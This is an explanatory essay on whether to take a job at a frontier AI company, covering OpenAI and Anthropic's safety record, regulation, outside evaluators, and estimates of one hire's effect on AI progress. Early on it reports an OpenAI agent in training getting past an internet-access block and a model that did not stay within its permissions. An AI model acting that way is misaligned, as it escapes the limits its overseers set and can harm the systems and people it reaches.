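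On 1 September, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that its new model, GPT-6 Astra, had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. This means that, with the right tools, Astra can find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI began releasing it to selected customers two days later, with stronger safeguards. Later that month, the company paused more work on its most capable models after an agent in training got past a block on internet access.

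OpenAI then shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. According to Reuters's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), the model had not reliably stayed within its permissions. This is the strongest sign that OpenAI takes safety seriously, because it gave up a planned release while its rivals were releasing new models.

But a model that exceeds its permissions is also a bad product. Business customers don't want an agent that might break into another company's systems, and OpenAI had reason to fear lawsuits. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California sued OpenAI in November over 80 incidents that the state called a loss of control. A careless company in OpenAI's position might well have shelved the model too. The delay was fairly short, since GPT-6.2 Astra was on sale by late November.

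An older case at Anthropic is less ambiguous. Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022, months before ChatGPT came out, and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. No regulator or scandal forced this decision, and Anthropic may have given up the lead in consumer chatbots by making it. But the company was much smaller then and had far less revenue to lose.

### What a company asks lawmakers for

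A company that really wants safety rules should support laws that would constrain it. Companies can support such laws in public while privately asking for weaker ones, so their positions on draft bills and their private lobbying are better evidence than their speeches.

Anthropic had a better public record on state AI regulation than most of its rivals. In June 2025 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued against a Republican proposal to ban state AI laws for ten years (CNA, *Anthropic CEO says proposed 10-year ban on state AI regulation 'too blunt'*). A year later Anthropic wrote that states should keep full authority to legislate unless there was a strong federal law.

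On 16 October 2026 Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating to a few congressional offices. Under the draft, developers would have to test their most powerful models, publish safety frameworks, protect whistleblowers and report serious incidents. Independent evaluators would examine the companies, which could pay them as long as the fee did not depend on the result. The government could also have a model stopped, in four steps:

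1. If evaluators find an imminent risk, they tell the Commerce Department within 72 hours. The risk has to be of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from causes such as a biological weapon, a cyberattack or loss of control.
2. The Commerce Secretary prepares a detailed case explaining how the harm could happen and why no milder measure would prevent it.
3. A federal court in Washington decides the case without deferring to the department's judgement.
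4. An order to stop lapses after 45 days unless the department proves its case again.

The bill would also override state laws on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, including much of what California and New York had passed. The leaked text mentioned states' power to halt a dangerous model. Rob Wiblin, host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, noticed that this clause was not linked to the part that overrides state law. As written, states would have kept that power, but he thought the clause made sense only if the drafters meant to take it away.

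Many safety advocates were furious about Anthropic's draft AI bill. In *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, Mowshowitz quotes Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode, who thought the bill would leave people less protected than existing law. Alex Bores, who sponsored New York's AI safety law, pointed out that the bill failed the test Anthropic itself had set in June for overriding the states. Critics often compared it with the FRONTIER Act, which two members of Congress introduced in July. Under that act, the government would license evaluators, and the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to restrict a model. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, concluded that Anthropic's business interests had outweighed its safety concerns.

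Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI was milder, calling the draft "pretty reasonable" and saying other frontier companies had done less, though he thought it weaker than the FRONTIER Act. He noted that someone who takes safety seriously might still limit emergency powers if they didn't trust the president to use them responsibly. Anthropic had good reason for distrust. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*, the Trump administration had banned the company from the Pentagon in February and made it suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks in June.

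This defence explains why a court is involved, but not why only one official may petition it. Wiblin suggested letting state attorneys general petition the same court. A judge would still protect companies from a vindictive president, and a president who favoured a reckless company could not block every case by doing nothing. This would have met Anthropic's concern while weakening the brake less.

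Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied that the draft did not include everything Anthropic wanted. He promised to rewrite the section on state law so that states could set standards for evaluators and regulate whether a company is able to shut down a model. He also pointed out that the draft would let a court halt a model used only inside a company, which Mowshowitz agreed was a big improvement. Wiblin's reading was that Cimino's proposed changes still would not let states halt a model themselves. Amodei conceded that Anthropic could have handled the matter better, but attributed this to communication.

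On 30 November Amodei published an essay with five principles for AI legislation. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, reports his warning that big technology companies should not be trusted to regulate themselves. Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January, so a strict bill will have a better chance of passing. If Anthropic supports one that gives the government an emergency brake it can use, that will be much stronger evidence that the company takes safety seriously than the essay is. A leaked draft is only an opening offer, and is better evidence of what a company would settle for than of everything it wants.

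### Letting outsiders in

Outside evaluators can check claims that the public can't. A company that lets them see its internal records and publish what they find risks embarrassment and loses some control over its secrets.

In September 2026 Amodei committed Anthropic to embedding independent evaluators in the company. Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same, with "employee-like access". Within a week more than 100 researchers and organisation leaders had signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They asked that evaluators keep full editorial control, disclose their terms, take no payment that depends on their findings and have no other significant business with the company. According to a Reuters report in NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, both companies first tried to keep significant control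 over what evaluators could publish, but Anthropic became more flexible as the talks went on.

The main arrangements differed a good deal by late November:

| Evaluator and company | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic, since October | Six people with company computers, office space and roughly the same tools as Anthropic's own risk teams, but no customer data, legal advice or model architecture | No approval needed; Anthropic can require narrow redactions, which METR may criticise publicly |
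| Apollo Research at OpenAI, for four months | Six people with selected models, training data and monitoring records; free discussion only with pre-approved staff | Two reports; nothing from staff conversations unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently |
| Transluce at OpenAI, for six weeks from early December | A handful of models, including at least one internal one, and selected alignment tests | Its own report, but only on released models; a board committee gets the full version |

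OpenAI also signed agreements with Goodfire and with METR, which will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Altman's promise went well beyond these agreements. Transluce, a nonprofit that studies how AI models behave, writes in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, complained that nobody could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Tomek Korbak, one of three safety researchers OpenAI had recently dismissed, called Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to drop quietly. OpenAI replied that embedded evaluation has no standards yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Assessors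 can also ask to speak to staff who are not on the approved list.

Anthropic had come closer to keeping its promise, but with only one evaluator. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit that reviews part of Anthropic's risk report, still needs the company's permission to publish.

The companies choose their evaluators, which makes independence hard to judge. Goodfire already sells to AI developers, and OpenAI's own researchers are the main audience for Goodfire's findings. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) thought this looked a lot like contract work. Transluce's arrangement is more reassuring, because it takes no payment from OpenAI beyond computing and workspace, and will report which requests for access OpenAI refused.

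Access can produce findings that a company might prefer not to advertise. On 5 November METR reported that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, even though Amodei had called for a slowdown. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) says Anthropic gave METR internal data and interviews with researchers for this work, which had started before the embedded programme. Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish said many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He accepted that heavy redactions made the report harder to check, but argued that the missing details would have shown other companies how to go faster. That is a reasonable concern, but it means readers must rely on METR's judgement. These arrangements also don't oblige a company to slow down if an evaluator is worried.

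### What people may say after they leave

Former employees know things that evaluators may never see. A company that lets them speak freely gives up an easy way to hide problems.

Until May 2024, staff leaving OpenAI risked losing shares they had already earned if they refused to sign a non-disparagement agreement. The agreement barred them from criticising the company and, according to 80,000 Hours, from acknowledging that the agreement existed. The journalist Kelsey Piper revealed the terms in *Vox*, and after an outcry OpenAI stopped the practice and released most former employees from their agreements. Altman said he was embarrassed and had not known about the threat to people's shares.

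So for years, a job applicant could have mistaken former employees' silence for satisfaction. Anthropic had also put non-disparagement terms in some severance agreements, though it did not threaten shares people had already earned. In July 2024 it admitted this and said it would stop using the terms and would not enforce existing ones. Both companies changed their practices only after outsiders started asking questions, so the changes are weaker evidence than if they had acted on their own. An applicant can ask to see the exit terms before signing anything, and ask whether former staff may disclose that an agreement exists.

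### Independent scorecards

Few applicants have time to check all of this, so some rely on scorecards. The best known is the AI Safety Index from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against the race to superintelligence. Independent experts grade companies in six areas: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and accountability, and information sharing.

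In the December 2025 edition, Anthropic and OpenAI received a C+ overall and Google DeepMind a C. xAI, Meta, DeepSeek and Z.ai received a D, and Alibaba Cloud a D−. No company scored above a D for existential safety, which covers plans for controlling systems more capable than people. These grades predate Anthropic's decision to drop its pledge, the attack on Hugging Face and the draft bill.

The index rewards disclosure, and some of the evidence comes from the companies themselves. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses 02* (2025), OpenAI reported that it had given outside testers early versions of its o3 model. Such an answer shows that testing took place, but not whether the testers had enough time or whether OpenAI would have changed its plans in response. Panel members also have to decide how to weigh a good whistleblowing policy against a weak plan for superintelligence.

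AI Lab Watch, a site run by the researcher Zach Stein-Perlman, put more weight on extreme risks. It scored companies on questions such as whether they could stop a scheming model from causing harm and whether they were preparing to secure their models against theft. He seems to have stopped updating it regularly in 2025, so its scores are mainly useful as a record of that time, but its categories are still a good guide to what to ask.

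A larger problem is that a scorecard measures a company's precautions, not its total effect on risk. A company graded C+ that leads in AI capabilities may do more harm than one graded D that is two years behind.

### Is Anthropic an alignment organisation?

Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, largely because they were worried about safety. It now sells some of the most capable models in the world, and it went public in November 2026. People who accept these facts still disagree about what kind of organisation it is.

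Anthropic assumes that other companies will build powerful AI whatever it does, and argues that it's therefore better for a company that worries about the risks to be among the leaders. Its researchers can study the newest models before anyone else, and it can set an example. 80,000 Hours thinks Anthropic's 2023 scaling policy influenced the frameworks that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted later. Being at the frontier also gives Anthropic more influence in Washington than an outside critic would have. Hashim says this influence has been a big part of the company's stated plan for years.

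Critics answer that Anthropic adds to the race it warns about, because each leading model it releases pushes rivals to hurry. Some early supporters understood that it would avoid pushing the frontier forward, and it has never published a clear account of what it told them. Its example can also make rivals less cautious, since they can now cite Anthropic's reasons for refusing to pause. Hashim says of the draft bill that Anthropic had gained the influence it wanted and used it to ask for a weaker law. Wiblin contrasts the bill with Amodei's estimate of a 25% chance that AI goes "really, really badly".

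Some safety research needs frontier models, but less of it than Anthropic's case suggests, since few published safety studies have needed one for their central result.

What would have happened without Anthropic is the hardest question to settle. In November 2026, the best models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were within four points of each other on the index Mowshowitz cited. Without Anthropic's models, the best remaining ones would be almost as capable, so its direct contribution to the frontier looks small. But competition from Anthropic may have made its rivals move faster, and nobody can measure by how much. If they would have gone nearly as fast anyway, Anthropic could be a large gain for alignment research that does only modest harm. The same research may not make up for the lost time if Anthropic turned a two-company race into a closer and faster one.

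Anthropic is a frontier AI company that also does a great deal of alignment research. Most jobs at any frontier company mainly help it succeed and build stronger models, so calling the whole company an alignment organisation is misleading. The description fits some of its teams much better, such as one that tests whether Claude deceives its users.

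## How much does one more employee speed AI up?

Some jobs at a frontier company speed up its progress much more than others. One engineer might halve the cost of a training run, while another might spend a year on a feature that the company drops. The effect of taking a job also depends on how many people already do similar work, and on what the company would have done if the applicant had declined.

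### Ranking the roles

The roles in this table run roughly from those that speed AI up most to those that speed it up least.

| Work | How it affects the pace of AI | Likely effect of one person |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining and scaling | Makes base models larger, or cheaper to train | Large |
| Reinforcement learning for reasoning and agents | Gives models new skills after pretraining | Large |
| Infrastructure | Keeps chips running and shortens experiments | Large |
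| Fundraising and publicity | Pays for chips, and draws rivals and investors into the field | Large for a few senior people |
| Product and sales | Brings in revenue for later training | Small to moderate |
| Other post-training | Shapes a model's tone, refusals and uses | Small to moderate |
| Alignment research | Makes models safer and often more useful | Usually small, with exceptions such as RLHF |
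| Evaluation | Can delay a release, or supply tasks for training | Small, in either direction |
| Policy | Can win looser rules or stricter ones | Usually small, in either direction |
| Security | Keeps thieves from copying a model | Probably slows the field slightly |

80,000 Hours thinks scaling, which means training larger models with more computing power and data, contributes most to AI progress. Better architectures, algorithms and data may also matter a great deal. Infrastructure belongs near the top too, because researchers need to run a huge number of experiments. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that only 10% of OpenAI's research computing power in 2024 went into final training runs, while the rest went into experiments and other training that never reached a public product. An engineer who stops experiments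 from crashing therefore speeds up many researchers.

Expert 1 in the 80,000 Hours survey singles out jobs in fundraising and in publicity that creates excitement about new capabilities. These jobs can speed a company up a lot, and they teach few skills useful in safety work. Ordinary sales jobs can also speed a company up, but less.

The last three kinds of work can slow AI down. Security staff, for example, stop a thief from getting years of research at once, which mostly slows developers willing to steal. Good security also reassures business customers, so it brings in some revenue.

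### Does post-training still matter less?

In an August 2024 update to its review, 80,000 Hours reported a general view that post-training was less likely to bring transformative AI closer, and that the next generation of models would improve mainly through scale, better data and better algorithms. It added that post-training makes better products, which attract investment that can pay for more basic progress.

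The following month OpenAI previewed o1, which it had used reinforcement learning to train to reason. DeepSeek soon reproduced many of o1's results with a fairly simple version of the method, and developers then used far more computing power for this kind of training.

The 2024 ranking is therefore out of date for people who design this kind of training. Someone who builds a simulated office where agents learn to fix software may now speed AI up as much as someone who works on pretraining. The ranking still holds for someone who adjusts how politely a chatbot declines requests. An applicant for a "post-training" job should ask whether the team teaches models new skills or shapes how they behave.

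Nobody can precisely separate the contribution of reinforcement learning from that of the base model, because reinforcement learning works better on a stronger base model. Developers have also published little about how the gains from reinforcement learning grow with computing power.

### One author among 6,000

Expert 8 in the 80,000 Hours survey argues that one more person hardly speeds AI up. About 6,000 authors attended the 2021 meeting of NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, so one more would have raised the total by about 0.017%. Billions of dollars already reward capabilities work, so a few more people who worry about AI would add little by joining. Expert 8 thinks they could do far more for safety by learning from other fields and influencing their employers. The argument does not cover large companies or funders, whose decisions affect many people's work at once.

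The figure of 6,000 is only a rough guide to how many people advance frontier AI. It includes many academics whose papers have no bearing on general AI, and it leaves out company engineers who never publish. People's contributions also differ widely, as Expert 9 stresses, and an average doesn't show this. If the top 1% of those 6,000 authors produced half of the progress, their average contribution would be 50 times the overall average.

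A small share of a very large effect can still be large. The argument that one more person adds little applies equally to alignment research. So if someone counts her tiny share of a job's benefits, she also has to count her equally tiny share of the harm and compare the two.

### Turning a share into hours

A simple formula gives a rough idea of how much sooner AGI would arrive because one person took a research job:

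days saved = *T* × *a* × (1 − *r*) / *N*

*T* is the number of days left until AGI, and *N* is the number of researchers working towards it. *a* measures how strongly progress responds to labour. An *a* of 0.5 means that 1% more researchers make progress 0.5% faster. *r* is replaceability, the share of the new employee's work that somebody else would have done if she had declined the job.

This example assumes *T* = 1,825 days (five years), *a* = 0.5, *r* = 0.7 and *N* = 5,000. These values are illustrative, since nobody has measured any of them well.

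1. One more researcher among 5,000 is an increase of 0.02%.
2. With *a* at 0.5, progress becomes 0.01% faster.
3. Over 1,825 days, that saves 0.18 days, or 4.4 hours.
4. A replacement would have saved 70% of that time anyway, which leaves 0.055 days, or about 1.3 hours.

Someone 50 times as productive as the average researcher would bring AGI forward by about 2.7 days. The formula also assumes the person stays until AGI arrives. An average researcher who leaves after two of the five years would bring it forward by about half an hour.

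Suppose that losing a year of preparation raises the chance of human extinction by one percentage point. Losing 1.3 hours then raises it by 0.00015 percentage points, which is an expected 12,000 deaths among the 8 billion people alive. The figure would be zero if the lost year made no difference, and someone who expects AI to cure major diseases would also count the lives saved by getting it sooner. Expert 8 doubts that earlier AGI reduces safety much, and this belief supports the conclusion at least as much as the 1/6,000 figure does.

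The same arithmetic gives a rough comparison with alignment work. If only 1,000 people work on alignment and the other inputs are the same, one more researcher brings alignment forward by 6.6 hours. Someone who split her time equally between alignment and capabilities work would then reduce risk unless a month of lost time does more than five times as much harm as a month of alignment progress does good. This comparison overstates the benefit of jobs that involve much less alignment work than that.

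### Which input matters most?

The formula multiplies its inputs, so doubling *T* or *a* doubles the answer. The most important input is therefore the one whose value here could plausibly be wrong by the largest factor. The next table changes one input at a time.

| Input | Values tried | Time saved |
|---|---|---|
| Productivity compared with the average researcher | 0.5 to 50 times | 39 minutes to 2.7 days |
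| Researchers, *N* | 20,000 down to 1,000 | 20 minutes to 6.6 hours |
| Replaceability, *r* | 0.95 down to 0 | 13 minutes to 4.4 hours |
| Time left, *T* | 1 to 10 years | 16 minutes to 2.6 hours |
| Response to labour, *a* | 0.15 to 0.7 | 24 minutes to 1.8 hours |

An employee's productivity matters by far the most. A very productive person is also harder to replace, which adds to her effect. If a replacement would do only 20% of the work of someone 50 times as productive, she would bring AGI forward by 7.3 days instead of 2.7. Most applicants can assume they would change the date of AGI by only hours, unless they have a record of important discoveries.

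A fundraiser can also matter more than a typical researcher. Suppose she raises enough to give her company 1% more computing power than it would otherwise have had, and the company has a fifth of the industry's total. If progress responds as strongly to computing power as to labour, it speeds up by 0.1%, which saves 1.8 days, or about 33 times as much as the average researcher saves.

The estimate of the number of researchers could be several times too high or too low. AllMind's *OpenAI to nearly double workforce to 8,000 by end-2026, FT reports* gives OpenAI's earlier headcount as 4,500. That count includes sales and product staff, and companies rarely say how many of their employees do research. According to figures from Cunningham and colleagues, staff at frontier companies grew two- to threefold a year from 2023 to 2025. If *N* doubled every year for five years while one person's output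 stayed the same, her 1.3 hours would shrink to about 22 minutes.

There is a little more evidence about *a*. Economists often use an input's share of spending to estimate how much it contributes, because a company that spends well would buy less of anything that contributes less than it costs. In a 2024 estimate, researchers' salaries made up around a third of the cost of training models, which suggests that *a* is about 0.33.

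A survey gives a similar estimate. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company asked its research staff what they would give up for three months to keep their AI coding agents. The median answer was 40% of the team's people or, in a separate question, 30% of its computing power. If these two losses would do equal damage, and doubling both people and computing power would double the team's output, *a* is about 0.4. The questions were hypothetical, so this is only a rough check. Both estimates cover only research effort. Models improve partly because companies spend more on the final training run, and another researcher does not speed up that spending, so *a* is probably lower than 0.4.

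### Would someone else do the job anyway?

Many people assume that a popular employer will just hire the next applicant, which would make *r* close to 1. Whether this is true and whether it would excuse someone for doing harmful work are separate questions.

80,000 Hours thinks the argument is fairly weak as a prediction. A company usually offers a job to the person it expects to do it best, so an offer is evidence that she would do more than the runner-up. High salaries and fast hiring also suggest that companies are short of talented people, in which case more applicants would mean more work gets done. The *‘AI economics’ directory*, a list of articles on the writer Gwern's website, includes a 2025 report that AI researchers were negotiating pay packages of $250 million. A company would be unlikely to offer that much if the next candidate were almost as good. But such packages went to a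 few stars, so they are little evidence of how easily a company could replace a junior engineer.

Replaceability also depends on how the company hires. If it has one vacancy and the runner-up would do 80% as much as its first choice, *r* is 0.8. If it hires everyone who meets its standard, each person who turns down an offer leaves it one employee short, and *r* is close to 0. A company trying to add thousands of people in a year is probably closer to the second case, at least for roles it finds hard to fill.

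Hiring one person also affects where the runner-up works. Suppose the runner-up joins a rival frontier company, taking a job that a third candidate would otherwise have got, and the third candidate goes to work for a bank. The industry has gained the first person and lost the third. If the third would have done half as much as the first, *r* is 0.5 for the industry, even though it was 0.8 for the company. If the third candidate goes into alignment research instead of banking, the first person's decision to take the job has an extra benefit that she won't know about.

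80,000 Hours concludes that replaceability is usually too hard to model to be an important factor, which is a good reason not to base a decision on an exact figure. An applicant can still roughly gauge how replaceable she is by asking how long the job has been open and how many people the company has turned down for it. Her effect also depends on what she would do otherwise. If her next-best offer is the same job at a rival, accepting this one hardly changes how fast the industry moves.

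### Could speed now prevent a jump later?

Suppose researchers find an important training method two years later than they otherwise would have. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the world's AI computing power grows about 3.3-fold a year. If that growth continued during the delay, the developer who found the method would have roughly 11 times as much computing power to use it with. This hardware overhang could cause a large jump in capabilities, because the developer could quickly train a much larger model or run 11 times as many copies. Everyone else would have less time to study the weaker versions first.

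Expert 6 in the 80,000 Hours survey describes a financial version of this argument. If companies already spend heavily on training, they have less room to increase spending suddenly when AGI is near. The world might then have longer with models almost as capable as AGI, which would draw attention to alignment and make it easier to study by experiment. But Expert 6 cautions that much alignment research does not need the most capable models, and that the field is growing at least partly for reasons unrelated to capabilities.

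In 2026 there was little sign of useful chips lying idle for long. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* reports that xAI could not use its Colossus 1 data centre and was handing it to Anthropic. So a sudden jump would more likely use chips that a company had switched from running products to training. Growth in the supply of chips might also slow. Local opposition helped stop at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

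The overhang argument also supports some jobs much better than others. It can favour finding a better training method early, while there is less computing power to use it with. But someone who designs faster chips or raises money for data centres adds to the computing power that makes a later jump dangerous. She can't use the argument to defend her work unless she thinks companies will use the new chips gradually as they arrive.

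A single researcher has as small an effect on the overhang as on the date of AGI. During a 1.3-hour delay, the world's computing power grows by about 0.02%. The overhang argument could make the researcher's effect a benefit rather than a harm, but the effect would be just as small.

The formula also wrongly treats the industry as one large team. 80,000 Hours notes that companies compete for chips, staff and investment, so one company's gain may partly come from slowing its rivals. But a company that pulls ahead can also make the others hurry, and its ideas can leak to them.

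### When AI does part of the research

AI agents now do some of the work that researchers used to do themselves. According to OpenAI, its agents' success rate on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours rose from 23% in March 2026 to 46% in October, and on four-to-eight-hour tasks from 13% to 35%. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports that by October each researcher was running agents for the equivalent of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per calendar day, 11 times as many as in May. In a small poll, 27 of 28 researchers preferred the newest internal model to the help of a mid-career engineer using a 2024 model.

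At present each new employee also gets agents to direct, so her share of the total work stays close to 1/5,000 even when the agents' work is counted. If agents worked independently and an agent workday were worth a human one, each agent would count as an extra researcher. 5,000 researchers with 5.7 agents each would then amount to 33,500, and one person's effect would fall from 1.3 hours to 12 minutes.

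How agents affect *a* depends on what they still can't do. Infobae reports that researchers in post-training and safety monitoring credited people with every main idea behind GPT-6.2 Astra, while pretraining researchers described developing some ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. As long as agents can run experiments quickly but people have to choose them, good judgement is scarce, and one more person who has it may add more than before. Once agents choose experiments as well as people do, another person will add almost nothing, and *a* will fall towards zero. One of the researchers had no confidence that people would keep their advantage for long.

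Research spending is already shifting towards agents. At the prices OpenAI charges customers, its median researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day in October. That comes to $600,000 over 250 working days, although running its own models costs OpenAI less than that. As companies spend more on agents, salaries become a smaller share of research costs, which was one of the few guides to *a*.

Automation could also shorten *T*. In November 2026 Mowshowitz wrote that superintelligent AI researchers might or might not arrive within a year if trends continued. If only a year were left, the average researcher would save 16 minutes.

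*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) describes how better AI systems could enlarge the effective research workforce, which would then build still better systems. Once AI does all the research, efficiency improvements at today's pace could enlarge the automated workforce 100-fold. If *N* were 100 times as large for the whole period, one person's 1.3 hours would shrink to 47 seconds.

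Such a loop doesn't multiply the number of days by which an earlier hire speeds AI up. If one researcher makes progress 0.003% faster at every stage, the industry reaches every stage 0.003% sooner, whether the later stages take years or weeks. But if months of ordinary progress fit into a day, losing even an hour of preparation could matter much more than it does now.

Cunningham and colleagues, most of whom are economists, doubt that the loop can sustain itself yet. They ask whether progress would keep accelerating if companies added no more people or chips. To find out, they multiply three numbers:

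- how much algorithms improve for each unit of growth in research effort, which they put at about 1
- how many points models gain on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, for each unit of improvement in algorithms, which they put at about 6.5
- how much each extra point increases research effort

The process speeds itself up if the product is greater than 1, which would require each extra point to increase research effort by about 15%.

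For the third number, Cunningham and colleagues compare Claude 3.7 Sonnet from early 2025 with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points more. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out, there was no clear evidence that AI made engineers faster. Staff at Anthropic later reported that Claude Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive. If that were true, each of the 16 points would have added about 9%, well below 15%. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. METR's survey of technical workers found self-reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, and a doubling would mean about 4% per point. They also think each point is adding more than it used to, so they don't rule out crossing the threshold soon.

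There are other reasons to treat the companies' figures with caution. OpenAI warns that agents' rising success may partly reflect changes in which tasks researchers give them. In September, OpenAI's first report called *Research acceleration* (2026) had already said that overall progress probably lags behind measures like these. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) points out that current tests measure parts of the loop, but not how much a better AI researcher speeds up later development.

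The models' rate of improvement has risen far less than 11-fold. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, gives OpenAI's estimate that the best models gained 16.4 points a year on its version of the Epoch index from August 2025. Epoch's estimate, which starts in late 2024, is 14 points a year, so the speed-up would be about 17% at most. However, much of the period came before the surge in agent use, and METR's finding that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier suggests a larger effect.

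Automation also changes which employees are easy to replace. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but at only 25% of tasks that involved writing code for the systems that run its models. They succeeded at 29% of tasks that involved building reinforcement learning environments, which are used to train and test models, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач*. If someone turns down a job monitoring training runs, an agent can do most of it, but the company still needs to find another person for a job building environments.

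## How does a job at a frontier company change the person who takes it?

Most applicants would change the date of AGI by only hours, but the job could affect everything they do afterwards. Someone might leave after two years with skills that make her far more useful to AI safety. Or she might stay for ten because she has stopped worrying about AI risk, or because leaving would cost her a million dollars.

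### The case for career capital

80,000 Hours considers frontier companies among the best places to gain career capital for work in AI safety, meaning the skills, contacts, reputation and savings that help a person achieve more later. An engineer who helps with a large training run learns things that few papers describe, such as why runs fail and which small experiments predict how a large model will behave. If she later drafts rules for a government, she will know which safety tests a developer can run in a week and which records a careless developer could leave incomplete. Former colleagues can tell her whether a proposal would work, and the company's name on her CV helps her get interviews.

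Career capital matters most early on, because a junior employee's direct work usually achieves less and she has longer to use what she learns. Suppose two years at a frontier company would make someone's later safety work 20% more productive than two years in a safety job would. An experienced researcher gives up two years of good safety work, and needs ten years of later safety work to make up for it. A beginner whose work would have been worth a quarter as much gives up the equivalent of half a year, which she makes up in two and a half years if she is fully productive afterwards.

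But if AGI is five years away, only three years remain after the job. The beginner barely comes out ahead and the experienced researcher falls well short of breaking even, before counting any harm from the capabilities work. So someone who expects AGI soon has less reason to follow the usual advice to build skills first. Some skills will also lose their value quickly, since AI agents can already do most of the work of monitoring a training run.

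Expert 1 in the 80,000 Hours survey thinks the skills a junior employee gains probably do more good than her capabilities work does harm, even on many views that count such work as harmful. This depends on what she does next. Expert 1 also warns about staying in a comfortable capabilities role, getting promoted repeatedly, and never getting round to the most important safety work.

### Other places to learn

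80,000 Hours lists several kinds of employer that offer similar experience, but they don't all teach the same things.

| Employer | What she could learn | What would be harder to learn |
|---|---|---|
| Government institutes, such as the UK AI Security Institute | Testing models for dangers; how officials make decisions | How companies train frontier models |
| Nonprofits, such as METR, Redwood Research and FAR AI | Designing safety experiments; getting agents to perform at their best | Running very large training jobs |
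| Universities | Research methods and judging evidence | Engineering at a large scale |
| Think tanks, such as RAND and the Centre for the Governance of AI | How to write and defend a policy | Hands-on technical work |
| Companies that apply existing models, such as Elicit | Building reliable products and checking their output | Pretraining |

Someone who wants to evaluate models may learn more at METR than in a frontier company's sales department, but a frontier company is probably a better place to find out how reinforcement learning changes a very large model's goals.

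Frontier companies can pay far more than government or academia. According to Eastmoney's *OpenAI英国员工去年人均薪酬逾230万英镑 近七成为股权奖励* (2026), OpenAI's British subsidiary had an average of 110 staff in 2025, at a cost of about £2.32 million each. Roughly two thirds of that was in shares, leaving about £790,000 in wages. The UK AI Security Institute advertised most of its technical jobs that year at £65,000 to £145,000, and the minimum stipend for a publicly funded PhD student was £20,780. A few very large awards may have raised OpenAI's average, but a typical engineer there would still take a large pay cut to work for the government.

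Safety jobs inside frontier companies also pay well. OpenAI advertised for a head of preparedness, to oversee its work on severe risks, at $555,000 a year plus shares (NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Outpaces Tech Companies With $1.5 Million Stock Compensation Per Employee*). Anthropic had more than 600 openings this autumn, and its base pay for staff software engineers, a senior grade, ranged from $350,000 to $850,000 (The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic IPO Could Make Hundreds Of Employees Millionaires*).

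### Changing one's mind without an argument

Expert 4 in the 80,000 Hours survey describes someone who joins OpenAI or DeepMind to learn, befriends AI researchers and comes to appreciate what the systems can do. She ends up agreeing that people exaggerate the risk, though she never hears an argument for this that would have convinced her when she started. Expert 1 has noticed that people at companies doing capabilities work tend to think alignment will be fairly easy, and guesses that much of this comes from motivated reasoning and social conformity.

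Expert 4's description also suggests how to tell drift from learning. Suppose an employee becomes less worried because a new monitoring method caught 95 of 100 deliberately sabotaged models, including kinds its designers had not seen. She could show that result to her earlier self, who might still disagree but would recognise it as evidence. If she is less worried because her colleagues are clever and kind and none seem alarmed, her earlier self probably wouldn't count that as evidence, because she already expected to like them.

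Employees can have good reasons to become less worried, because they see tests and safeguards that outsiders don't. What they see can also alarm them, and the next section covers people who resigned for that reason. People who spend all their time with worried friends also face social pressure, but toward worry.

Nobody seems to have published a study that followed the same employees' views of AI risk over several years, so it is hard to tell whether the job changes people's views or whether people with certain views are more likely to join and stay. If 60 of a company's 100 employees are worried about AI risk, and 30 of them leave along with 10 of the others, the share of worried staff falls from 60% to 50% without anyone changing their mind. 80,000 Hours points out that managers and staff are selected for believing in the company's decisions, so an applicant who only talks to them will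 get a biased picture.

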